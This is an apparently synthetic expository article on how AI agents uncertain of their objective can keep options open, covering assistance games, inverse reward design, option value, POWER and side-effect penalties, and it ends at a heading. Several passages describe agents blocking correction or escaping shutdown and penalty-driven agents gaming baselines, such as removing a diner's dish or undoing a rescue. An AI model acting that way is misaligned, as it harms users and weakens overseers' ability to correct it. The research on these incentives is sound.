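# Keeping options open and asking questions when an AI agent is unsure of its objective

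## What does it mean for an agent to be unsure of its objective?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of actions on a person's behalf, such as sorting files, booking travel or steering a robot. The person conveys only part of their objective, usually in a short instruction and sometimes through a record of how they did the job before. Often several objectives fit this information, so the agent has to act, hold back or ask without knowing which one the person means. The study of this problem draws on decision theory and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from numerical scores.

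A user tells an agent to clear a folder. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as which files the folder holds and whether copies exist elsewhere. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and it may lead to a new state. Here the agent can delete the files or archive them, which empties the folder but keeps the files in storage. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* represents an objective by giving outcomes numerical scores. States, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function together make up a *Markov decision process*. When all of these are known, the best policy can be computed.

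In the folder case, the agent does not know the reward function because two candidates fit the instruction. If the user does not want the files, deleting is worth 10 and archiving 6, since an archive takes up space and clutters later searches. If the user needs the files, deleting is worth −50 and archiving 2, since archiving clears the folder and preserves the files but makes them harder to retrieve. The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the candidate reward functions, here 0.95 to "unwanted" and 0.05 to "needed". *Reward ambiguity* is the state in which several reward functions fit everything that people have told or shown the agent, and it can persist even after the agent has read every file in the folder.

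### A game in which only one player knows the score

The standard model of this situation is the *assistance game*, in which a person and an agent share one reward function that only the person knows. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) sets out an early version. The person starts with a goal from a finite set, such as the directory where they want to save a document. The assistant sees the state of the computer and every click but not the goal, and after each click it can offer a shortcut or do nothing. Its task is to maximise the total reward from the person's point of view. This version treats the person as a fixed part of the environment, with habits that may be good or bad and that the assistant has to predict.

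*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second decision-maker. Its definition lists the states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities of each next state, a set of possible reward parameters θ, a reward function that depends on θ, a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor for later rewards. At the start, θ is drawn at random. Only the person observes it, but both players know the distribution it came from. At every step, both see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Because the reward is shared, the person gains by teaching and the agent gains by learning, so a designer doesn't need to add either as a separate aim.

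"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and a mixed pair is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if only her own items counted. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes a mixed pair, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better with the mixed pair, which loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. An agent that assumes her actions simply show what she likes will therefore misread a person who is trying to teach it.

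That work shows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief, so the agent can forget the details of the history. It also shows that the best policy for an agent that will learn nothing more maximises the average reward function, with each candidate weighted by its probability. For example, if the robot has concluded that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with all values equally likely, it should act as if θ were 1/6.

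Solving such games is hard. Fern and colleagues proved that their version is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, so nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. For years researchers kept to toy cases with about ten possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a Minecraft building game with over 10^400 possible goal structures. Its assistant works out the intended house from what its partner builds, and with a simulated partner it cut that partner's building actions from about 200 to 158. A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that built little or nothing, because most early guesses about an unknown house are wrong and reduce the reward.

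The model also assumes that the person knows the objective from the start, so it poorly describes a user who has forgotten what is in the folder.

### Why instructions and demonstrations leave several candidates

An agent can't always clear up the ambiguity by watching the user. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) notes that a large set of reward functions makes any given behaviour optimal. A function that scores every outcome zero, for example, fits whatever the person does. Less trivial functions cause more trouble. Suppose the user has emptied this folder on each of the last five Fridays. They may never want anything in it, or they may want nothing older than a week, or nothing that they have already copied elsewhere. All three objectives fit what the user did on those Fridays,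 but they could require different actions on the sixth.

More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, whether the data are expert demonstrations or comparisons in which a person picks the better of two courses of action. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found that, for one standard class of problems, demonstrations of the same objective in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can be enough to determine the objective. For the folder, this would mean watching the user deal with other folders where the three objectives call for different actions.

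Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that rules out some reward functions. The agent keeps the functions that satisfy every constraint, and there is reward ambiguity if more than one remains.

All of this assumes that the agent knows how the person's behaviour relates to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, if a user deletes a folder, the observer can't tell from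 the deletion alone whether the user wanted it gone or wanted to keep it and made a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what the person wants, because some absurd explanations are also very simple. One is that the person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless. Another is that they want exactly the actions they take. A third is that they want the opposite of what they seem to want and pursue it as badly as possible, which is hardly more complex than the sensible explanation. Watching the person in more environments does not remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions about human rationality that behaviour alone cannot supply.

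How much this matters in practice depends on how good those assumptions are. People make them about each other all the time and often agree, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. Algorithms mostly model people as choosing the best action with some random noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that people's errors are systematic. For example, people overweight the near future in a way that the usual exponential discounting does not capture. An agent with the wrong model of its user can become confident in a false belief, which is worse than being unsure.

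Instructions have gaps because the people who give them have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. If the robot then encounters lava, for which her function has no sensible value, it may drive straight in because it maximises the function as written.

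They propose treating the stated reward function as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer tends to write down functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. The probability that she states a function w̃ when her true one is w is proportional to exp(β·V), where V is the true reward she can expect from a robot that follows w̃ in that environment, and β measures how good she is at design. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about w. Alice's environment held no lava, so a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. Her stated function is equally good evidence for both, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before she wrote it.

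Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the robot then faced maps with 5 percent lava. The robot drew samples from its belief about the objective and planned for the worst of them. It ran into lava less often than a robot that took the stated function literally, even when no sensor had a label for lava. The method worked less well when the robot first sorted all terrain into the types Alice knew, because it could then mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold.

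The user who typed "clear this folder" was probably thinking of last month's temporary files. A signed contract that a colleague saved there yesterday corresponds to the lava. The instruction gives little evidence about whether the user wants to remove everything or everything except things like the contract, so the agent's probability of 0.95 must rest mostly on other evidence, such as how often similar folders contain something important.

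### Three rules for acting on what the agent already knows

Suppose that the agent must choose now, once, and will hear nothing more. Three rules are in common use.

The first approach is to maximise expected reward. Deleting yields 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7.0 and archiving yields 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 = 5.8, so the agent deletes. This applies the average-reward result from the assistance game to a single choice.

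Under the second rule, the agent picks the action whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is −50 for deleting and 2 for archiving, so the agent archives.

The third is minimax regret, which Regan and Boutilier developed for agents with incomplete reward functions in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). An action's regret under a given reward function is how far it falls short of the best action under that function. The agent chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Deleting has a regret of 2 − (−50) = 52 if the user needs the files, while archiving has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4 if the user does not want them, so the agent again archives.

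| Action | Files unwanted (0.95) | Files needed (0.05) | Expected reward | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −50 | **7.0** | −50 | 52 |
| Archive | 6 | 2 | 5.8 | **2** | **4** |

If the agent may also choose at random, it can lower the largest expected regret slightly, to about 3.7, by deleting one time in fourteen. This changes little here, so the example does not include it.

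The rules differ in how they use the 0.95. Under expected reward, deleting is better only while the probability of "unwanted" is above 52/56, or about 0.929, so an agent that overestimates that probability by three percentage points can pick the wrong action by its own standard. The other two rules ignore the probability. Under them, the agent would archive even at 0.9999, which would waste a lot of storage over thousands of folders. Lazzati and Metelli plan for the worst case because their agent has a set of candidates and no probabilities over them. That is reasonable in their setting, but it is hard to defend when the agent has a belief that deserves some trust.

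The worst-case rule has a second weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed in their 2017 work on reward design. A reward function has no natural zero, so adding the same amount to every outcome under one function does not change how that function ranks the actions. It can, however, change which action the worst-case rule picks. Suppose everything is measured relative to deletion. Deleting then scores 0 whether or not the files are needed, and archiving scores −4 if they are unwanted and 52 if they are needed. The user's preferences have not changed, but the worst case is now 0 for deleting and −4 for archiving, so the agent deletes. Anyone using the rule therefore has to justify the choice of zero point. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid maps, the best choice was the average behaviour from the designer's own environment, and they expected the best choice to vary from case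 to case.

Regret avoids this problem because it compares actions only under the same reward function, and expected reward avoids it because the shift moves both actions equally. But a change of scale can affect both. Armstrong and Mindermann call it harmless to multiply a reward function by a positive number, which is true for a single known function but not when there are two candidates. Doubling the "needed" column to −100 and 4 doesn't change the preference of a user who needs the files, who still prefers archiving, but archiving now also has the higher expected reward, 5.9 against 4.5. The agent cannot work out how bad a lost file is compared with a cluttered archive just by seeing which action the user prefers in each case.

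Lazzati and Metelli complain that most existing methods use none of these rules. These methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the set that fits the data and treat it as the true one, without estimating the possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli's alternative, applied to choosing a policy, amounts to minimax regret. They use the remaining regret to measure how uninformative the feedback was. In the folder example, this regret is 4. When it is too large to accept, they advise collecting more feedback if any is available.

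None of the three rules can take that advice into account, because each scores the two actions as if the agent had no later choice to make. If the agent archives the files on Friday and the user says on Monday that they were rubbish, it can delete them then. If it deletes them on Friday and the user needed them, it cannot get them back. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game of this kind, in which the person reveals the true reward function only after some time has passed. They compare the agent to a driver who has no passenger yet and waits within easy reach of many likely customers. The 5.8 for archiving does not include the value of being able to choose again on Monday, and neither figure accounts for the option of asking the user on Friday, before the agent touches the folder.

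## What is it worth to keep options open?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has the same gap as the scores of 5.8 and 7.0, because it recommends a project whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, examined this rule for decisions such as whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. A planner who leaves a valley alone this year can decide next year whether to build on it, perhaps after finding out that a plant there yields a drug, but a planner who builds this year cannot get the valley back. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises the result that a planner who faces such an all-or-nothing choice and expects to learn more can do best by delaying, even when waiting has a cost.

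Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar conclusion about business investment in 1994. *Option value*, an encyclopaedia entry on the discussion site EA Forum, retells their example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $600. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen loses the first sale, but this plan is worth $773 in today's money. The ability to wait is therefore worth $173.

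Both arguments need uncertainty, an action that nobody can undo and a chance to learn before acting. The folder has all three.

### The folder when the agent may learn more

Suppose the agent archives the files on Friday and has probability q of learning by Monday whether the user wants them. If it learns that they are unwanted, it deletes them and gains the remaining 4, for a total of 10. If it learns that the user needs them, it leaves them in the archive and scores 2. It also leaves them there if it learns nothing. The files are unwanted with probability 0.95, so being sure to learn the answer would add 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 to the expected score, and archiving is worth 5.8 + 3.8q. Deleting is worth 7.0 whatever the agent learns afterwards, so archiving is better once q exceeds 1.2/3.8, or about 0.32.

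An agent that would delete if it had to make a final decision now should therefore archive instead if it has roughly a one-in-three chance of learning what the user wanted.

This threshold depends heavily on the agent's belief. If p is the probability it assigns to "unwanted", the same calculation gives a threshold of 14 − 13/p. The agent should archive if q is above 0.02 when p is 0.93, above 0.60 when p is 0.97, and above 0.87 when p is 0.99. An error of two percentage points in p can therefore matter more than a large error in q.

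Field studies of the value of waiting are scarce and disagree about its size. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which the chance to learn justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values of forest and farmland correctly. It also reports a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents implicitly wanted compensation for giving up a year in which to learn more, equal to over 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup.

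### Quasi-option value and option value

Economists use two measures of the value of waiting, and their names are easy to confuse. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes them by what the decision-maker compares.

*Quasi-option value* is what later information is worth, given that the irreversible action has not been taken. It is the value of archiving with news minus the value of archiving without news. At q = 1 these values are 9.6 and 5.8, so the quasi-option value is 3.8.

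*Option value* is the extra value an agent gets from choosing after it learns more, compared with committing to its best choice now. When the news is certain, the best plan is worth 9.6. The best fixed choice, deleting, is worth 7.0, so the option value is 2.6.

The gap of 1.2 is the value the agent loses by archiving the folder if it learns nothing. Fisher argued in 2000 that option value and quasi-option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) disputed this in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*. In their formula, which Traeger restates, option value equals quasi-option value plus a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from waiting without news. For the folder, the pure postponement value is 5.8 − 7.0 = −1.2.

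| Chance of learning the truth, q | Value of archiving | Quasi-option value | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.56 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.70 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 9.60 | 3.80 | 2.60 |

At q = 0.2 the quasi-option value is positive, but the agent should still delete, because 0.76 is less than the 1.2 it loses by archiving. The option value is zero, since the agent can decline to use an option that gains it nothing. The EA Forum entry allows option value to be negative, but Traeger's definition does not. Option value is more convenient for deciding what to do, because the agent should wait whenever it is positive. Quasi-option value shows how much of the case for waiting comes from the news.

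Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, add that the two values can be equal when an agent would wait even if it expected no news. For example, if the probability of "unwanted" is 0.90, archiving is the best fixed choice, and both values are 3.6 if news is certain. Authors also use the terms differently. The OECD chapter calls the difference between waiting and the best immediate commitment "quasi-option value", which is option value as defined here.

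### What happens if the agent hears nothing

The figures of 3.8 and 0.32 hold only if an agent that hears nothing leaves the files in the archive for good. In Traeger's comparison, the decision-maker can act later even without news. If the agent may delete on Monday without news, and the delay does no harm, archiving first is worth at least 7.0. The quasi-option value at q = 1 then falls to 2.6, the same as the option value, which doesn't change. Archiving is worth 7.0 + 2.6q, so any chance of news makes it better than deleting on Friday.

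The two versions also differ in which information has value. When the agent leaves files archived by default, the 3.8 comes entirely from learning that the user does not want them, because only that would change what the agent does. When it deletes them by default, the 2.6 comes entirely from learning that the user needs them, which happens with probability 0.05 and saves 52.

This matters because users are more likely to report that they need a file than that they don't. Someone who can't find a contract will probably complain, but someone whose unwanted files are out of sight has little reason to write in. An agent that archives indefinitely may therefore have a useful q well below 0.32. An agent that archives for a month and then deletes unless someone objects uses the complaints that people do send. If half of the users who need the files object in time, this plan is worth 8.3, minus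 the inconvenience of a month's clutter.

### When the truth arrives at a random time

Most tasks involve many actions, and the agent rarely knows when a correction will come. Turner and colleagues model this with an assistance game they call a *delayed specification game*, in which the person reveals the true reward function at a random step t. The agent learns nothing more about the objective before then, and afterward it follows the best policy for that function. The remaining problem is how the agent should act before step t.

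They measure how well a state preserves the agent's options with a quantity called *POWER*. This is the agent's average ability, from a given state, to achieve objectives drawn from a stated distribution. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the definition is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the distribution, and V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward that an agent who knows R can expect from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the current step's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total to a per-step figure, so POWER is 1 if the reward is 1 at every step.

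This applies to the folder if the agent earns its score each day instead of once. The agent can move from "archived" to "deleted" but not back. From "archived", an agent that knows the truth can earn 10 a day if the files are unwanted and 2 a day if they are needed, so the POWER of that state is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. From "deleted", it earns 10 or −50 a day and cannot change this, so the POWER is 7.0.

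Turner and colleagues' Theorem 2.7 splits the expected value of a policy into what the agent earns before it can use the revelation and what it can achieve afterwards. Write R̄(s) for the reward of state s averaged over the agent's belief, and s₀, s₁ and so on for the states it visits. Then:

value = average of (1 − γ) × [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + average of γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)

The averages are over the possible revelation times and the states the agent may reach. The first term is the average-reward rule applied to the steps up to and including t, the last step at which the agent enters a state without knowing the truth. The second term is the agent's ability to do well from the state it then occupies. The factor γᵗ⁺¹ gives this ability less weight when the revelation comes later. Multiplying the rewards by 1 − γ puts both terms on the same per-step scale.

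If the agent archives a folder on day 0 and leaves it there until day t, the formula gives archiving a value of 5.8 + 3.8γᵗ⁺¹. This is the earlier result with γᵗ⁺¹ in place of q, so delaying a correction lowers the value of archiving in the same way as making the correction less likely. With γ at 0.9, archiving is worth 7.82 if the correction comes on day 5. If it comes on day 10, archiving is worth 6.99, and the agent does slightly better by deleting the folder on day 0.

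If every state has the same average reward, policies differ only in the POWER term, so the agent should keep its options open. If every state has the same POWER, nothing the agent does before the revelation affects its prospects afterwards, so it should maximise average reward until then.

### A fixed chance of revelation at each step

The agent may know only roughly how long a correction will take. Turner and colleagues recommend assuming a constant chance at every step, since among the distributions with a given average waiting time, this one builds in the least additional information. Let q now stand for the chance per step, so that the average wait is 1/q. Their Theorem 2.9 shows that the agent can then act as though it faced an ordinary Markov decision process with this reward for each state:

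R′(s) = (1 − q) × R̄(s) + q × average of V*(s)

The agent also replaces the discount factor γ with (1 − q)γ. At each step, it learns its true objective with probability q and can then earn the best achievable total from that state; otherwise it collects the average reward. The heavier discount reflects the chance that the agent has already learned its objective and stopped following its waiting policy.

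In the folder example, the agent earns 1.2 a day less while it keeps the files archived than if it had deleted them. Each day there is a chance q of a revelation, after which the agent earns on average 2.6 a day more than if it had deleted them. Waiting is worthwhile if 2.6 × q × γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 1.2. With γ at 0.9, q has to exceed about 5.1 percent a day, which means an average wait of less than 20 days. For a more patient agent, with γ at 0.99, a chance of about 0.5 percent a day is enough, and the average wait can be as long as seven months.

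The theorem also makes the agent's problem much easier to solve, because efficient methods exist for ordinary Markov decision processes. But the agent still needs the best achievable total from every state under every candidate objective, or a good estimate of the average. Turner and colleagues used small grid worlds in their experiments partly because exact solvers can handle them.

A constant chance also means that if the agent was right to wait on Monday, it should keep waiting for as long as the silence lasts and never give up and delete the files. In practice, silence usually provides some evidence about what users want. If users who need their files object within a month half of the time, a month without objections raises the probability that the files are unwanted from 0.95 to about 0.974. Turner and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the time of the revelation is independent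 of both the true objective and the agent's actions.

### When no correction is coming

As the expected time until the agent learns its objective approaches infinity, the POWER term approaches zero, and the agent does best by maximising average reward. In the folder example, that means it chooses to delete. The OECD chapter makes the same point about public projects, where delay has no benefit if nobody can find out what is unknown.

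An agent that archives "to be safe" is therefore assuming that someone will notice, say something and still be able to redirect it. The agent's conduct can make each of these more or less likely. A user who finds an empty folder and no explanation may never learn that there is an archive, while a short note saying where the files went would raise q. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may also lower the chance of correction by moving out of reach, or by blocking the correction in order to protect its current objective. Their theorem does not account for these effects because it takes the timing of the revelation as given.

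### When more learning leads to less caution

Intuitively, the more an agent expects to learn, the more flexible it should remain. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for all-or-nothing choices. Better information cannot lower the value of the action that leaves a second decision open, and it does not affect the value of the irreversible action. So an agent that would wait when expecting poor information will also wait when expecting better information. The result applies to the choice between deleting the whole folder and archiving it.

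When the choice is one of degree, expecting to learn more doesn't always lead people to keep more options open. Epstein found that it does for a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into highway. The more she will learn before a second round of building, the less she paves now. He also found that the prospect of better information can lead people to save less, even though saving is the flexible choice because money spent today is gone.

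For example, suppose a person lives for three periods and gets utility −1/c from consuming c in each, so she strongly dislikes consuming little in any period. Savings from the first period keep their value, while savings from the second either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chances. She should save 71.1 percent of her wealth in the first period if she won't learn the return before her second saving decision, and 70.3 percent if she will. The information lets her divide her remaining money better between the last two periods. Since she expects to be better off then, she spends slightly more in the first period to even out her well-being over time.

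Narain and colleagues trace the failure to this desire for evenness, which arises when high consumption in one period does little to make up for low consumption in another. They consider this a special case because the benefits of most investments simply add up over time. An agent that has to spread a limited budget over several stages of a job could still have this problem, although the effect in the example above is less than one percentage point.

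They also dispute another of Epstein's exceptions, a firm that buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Epstein showed that better information could make the firm buy either more machinery or less. Narain and colleagues reply that which amount is more flexible depends on the technology. A small stock of machinery leaves a wider range of output within reach if workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does if they can't. By this measure, better information moves the firm towards flexibility in both cases. This preserves the principle but makes it harder to apply, because an agent may have to work out which of its actions keeps more options open. A coding agent, for instance, may not know whether a general design or a minimal one will leave more room for what the user turns out to want.

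### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Waiting does not always keep every option open, and the OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example. A government that postpones action avoids spending money it could never recover, but warming continues and may cause irreversible damage. Acting and waiting both close off options, so the planner has to account for both losses. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an action or remove the chance to take it altogether.

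The same can happen in the folder example. Suppose the agent moves 0.05 of its probability from "unwanted" to a third candidate, in which the files hold confidential records that the user wants gone today. Under this objective, deleting is worth 10, while archiving is worth −50 because the archive copies the records to other machines before anyone can stop it. Deleting is still worth 7.0 on average, but archiving first and then learning the truth for certain is worth 0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × (−50) = 6.6, so archiving is no longer justified even when correction is guaranteed.

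The files and the available actions are the same, but adding an objective to the agent's list has made the safe action the riskier one. Whether a state keeps options open therefore depends on which objectives the agent considers and how likely it thinks each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution over objectives is hard to specify.

Leaving out an objective can make a harmful action look harmless. If the agent had never considered that the user might need the files, "archived" and "deleted" would have the same POWER of 10, and it would delete at once. Including every conceivable objective can make the agent protect files that nobody needs. If it gives each of the two states an independent random score between 0 and 1, both have an average reward of 1/2, but the POWER is 2/3 for "archived" and 1/2 for "deleted", so any chance of a later correction favours archiving.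 The agent would preserve a folder of temporary files as carefully as a folder of signed contracts, because its distribution doesn't reflect which of them people tend to want back.

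## How can an agent be made to keep options open, and whose options?

An agent in a delayed specification game needs a belief over objectives to value its options, and that belief is hard to write down. Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to do without one. They had the agent follow its stated reward function and subtracted a penalty for whatever its actions put out of reach. They wanted to prevent *side effects*, which are changes to the world that the task did not require and that may matter under the true objective. For example, a robot might break a vase while carrying a box across a room, or an agent might destroy a contract while clearing a folder.

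Such an agent takes the folder instruction at face value. It scores deleting at 10 and archiving at 6 without accounting for the possibility that the user might need the files, so only the penalty can stop it from deleting them.

### Counting the states that remain within reach

The simplest penalty applies whenever the agent can no longer return to the state it started from. This stops working once the task itself requires an irreversible action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that the agent then receives no greater penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. If a user asks the agent to permanently delete one expired file, the agent incurs the full penalty for that file and can delete everything else without further penalty.

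Their alternative, *relative reachability*, counts how many states have become harder to reach. Write R(x; y) for the ease of getting from state x to state y. It equals γ raised to the number of steps on the quickest route, or 0 if there is no route. The penalty compares the current state s with a *baseline* state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

penalty(s) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

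The agent receives its task reward minus β times this penalty, and the designer chooses β.

Suppose the files can be in the folder, in the archive or gone. The agent can move them between the folder and the archive, and it can delete them from either. For simplicity, let γ be 1, so that R is 1 if a route exists and 0 otherwise. Archiving leaves all three states within reach, so its penalty is 0. Deleting puts two of them out of reach, so its penalty is 2/3. The agent archives if β × 2/3 is more than the 4 points it gains by deleting, which happens when β is above 6.

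Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, small maps of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where the box stays forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so the simple penalty was the same for both, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box aside, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

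The measure is less sensitive to the scale of a loss than this test suggests. If an agent can keep or delete each of n files in a folder, there are 2ⁿ possible states, and deleting one file rules out the half in which that file exists. Deleting a second file rules out half of the rest. After k deletions the penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the first deletion adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001. After ten deletions, the agent has almost no reason to spare the remaining files. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people, but this brings back the problem of finding out what people want.

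Their tests also tuned β using a hidden score that represented the designer's true preferences. A designer who is unsure of the objective has no such score.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure lost options with reward functions instead of states. Their method, known as AUP, gives the agent a set of *auxiliary reward functions*. The agent does not pursue these, but it incurs a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them. For each auxiliary function, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the largest discounted total the agent could earn if it took action a in state s and then did its best. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

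penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / [sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

The division is there because reward functions have no natural scale. The number λ has the same role as β, and Turner and colleagues loosely describe it as the designer's estimate of how wrong the stated reward function might be.

The folder example can use two auxiliary functions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first gives a reward of 1 for each day that the files exist anywhere, and the second gives 1 for each day that the folder is empty. If the agent does nothing today, it can still get 10 under the first function and 9 under the second, because it can clear the folder tomorrow. Archiving allows 10 under both, so its penalty is 0 + 1 = 1. Deleting allows 0 under the first and 10 under the second, so its penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. Dividing by 19 gives penalties of 0.05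 and 0.58, and the agent archives if λ is above 7.6.

If a designer gives the agent one auxiliary function per file, the agent's penalty grows steadily with each deletion. But Turner and colleagues found that the functions don't have to relate to the task. They used functions that gave every state a random score between 0 and 1, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others. Broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce any kind of widget, including the kind the owner turns out to want.

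The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which is why archiving incurred a penalty above. Turner and colleagues designed it this way so that the agent would have no reason to escape shutdown.

### Compared with what?

Every penalty of this kind depends on its baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent a reason to do something strange.

Suppose the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. While the agent works, a colleague begins deleting her own old drafts from the same folder. Each deletion puts states out of the agent's reach, and the agent is penalized as if it had deleted the draft itself. It can avoid the penalty by locking the folder. Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP's measure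 took the dish off the belt before the diner could eat it.

Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this, since the colleague would have deleted her drafts anyway. But suppose a program wipes the folder every night and the user asks the agent to rescue a contract. The rescue is worth 10, and the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for every day on which its options differ from the baseline, in which the contract is gone. Over 20 days, rescuing the contract and keeping it safe is worth 10 − 20 = −10. Rescuing it, collecting the reward and putting it back in the folder the next day is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent does best by undoing the rescue. Agents in another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds likewise lifted a vase off a conveyor belt for a reward and then put it back to be smashed.

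Turner and colleagues address this problem with the *stepwise* baseline, which compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once. Keeping the contract is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Putting it back lowers the total to 8, because that is another action with its own effect.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is intact just after the drop, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing since. To catch this, the agent can simulate doing nothing for many steps, once with the action and once without it, and compare the results. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a case where this isn't enough. An agent has to open the front door to go to the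 shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent gets a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never acted, the vase stays whole in that baseline, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

| Baseline | Colleague deletes her drafts | Agent rescues a contract | Agent leaves a door open |
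|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent blocks her | Keeps the contract | Closes the door |
| Agent never acted | Leaves her alone | **Puts it back** | Closes the door |
| Agent skipped its latest action | Leaves her alone | Keeps the contract | **Leaves it open** |

Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline in 2018 and the never-acted baseline in 2020. These baselines give different results in the vase and contract cases. In both cases, the agent has changed what would otherwise happen, and the baseline determines whether it has a reason to change it back. It should do so for the vase but not for the contract because of what the person wants, and the baseline contains no information about what the person wants.

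Doing nothing is also not always a sensible default. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. An agent driving the car could therefore spill coffee over the seats without any penalty, because the outcome is compared with a crash.

### Rewarding what the agent could do next

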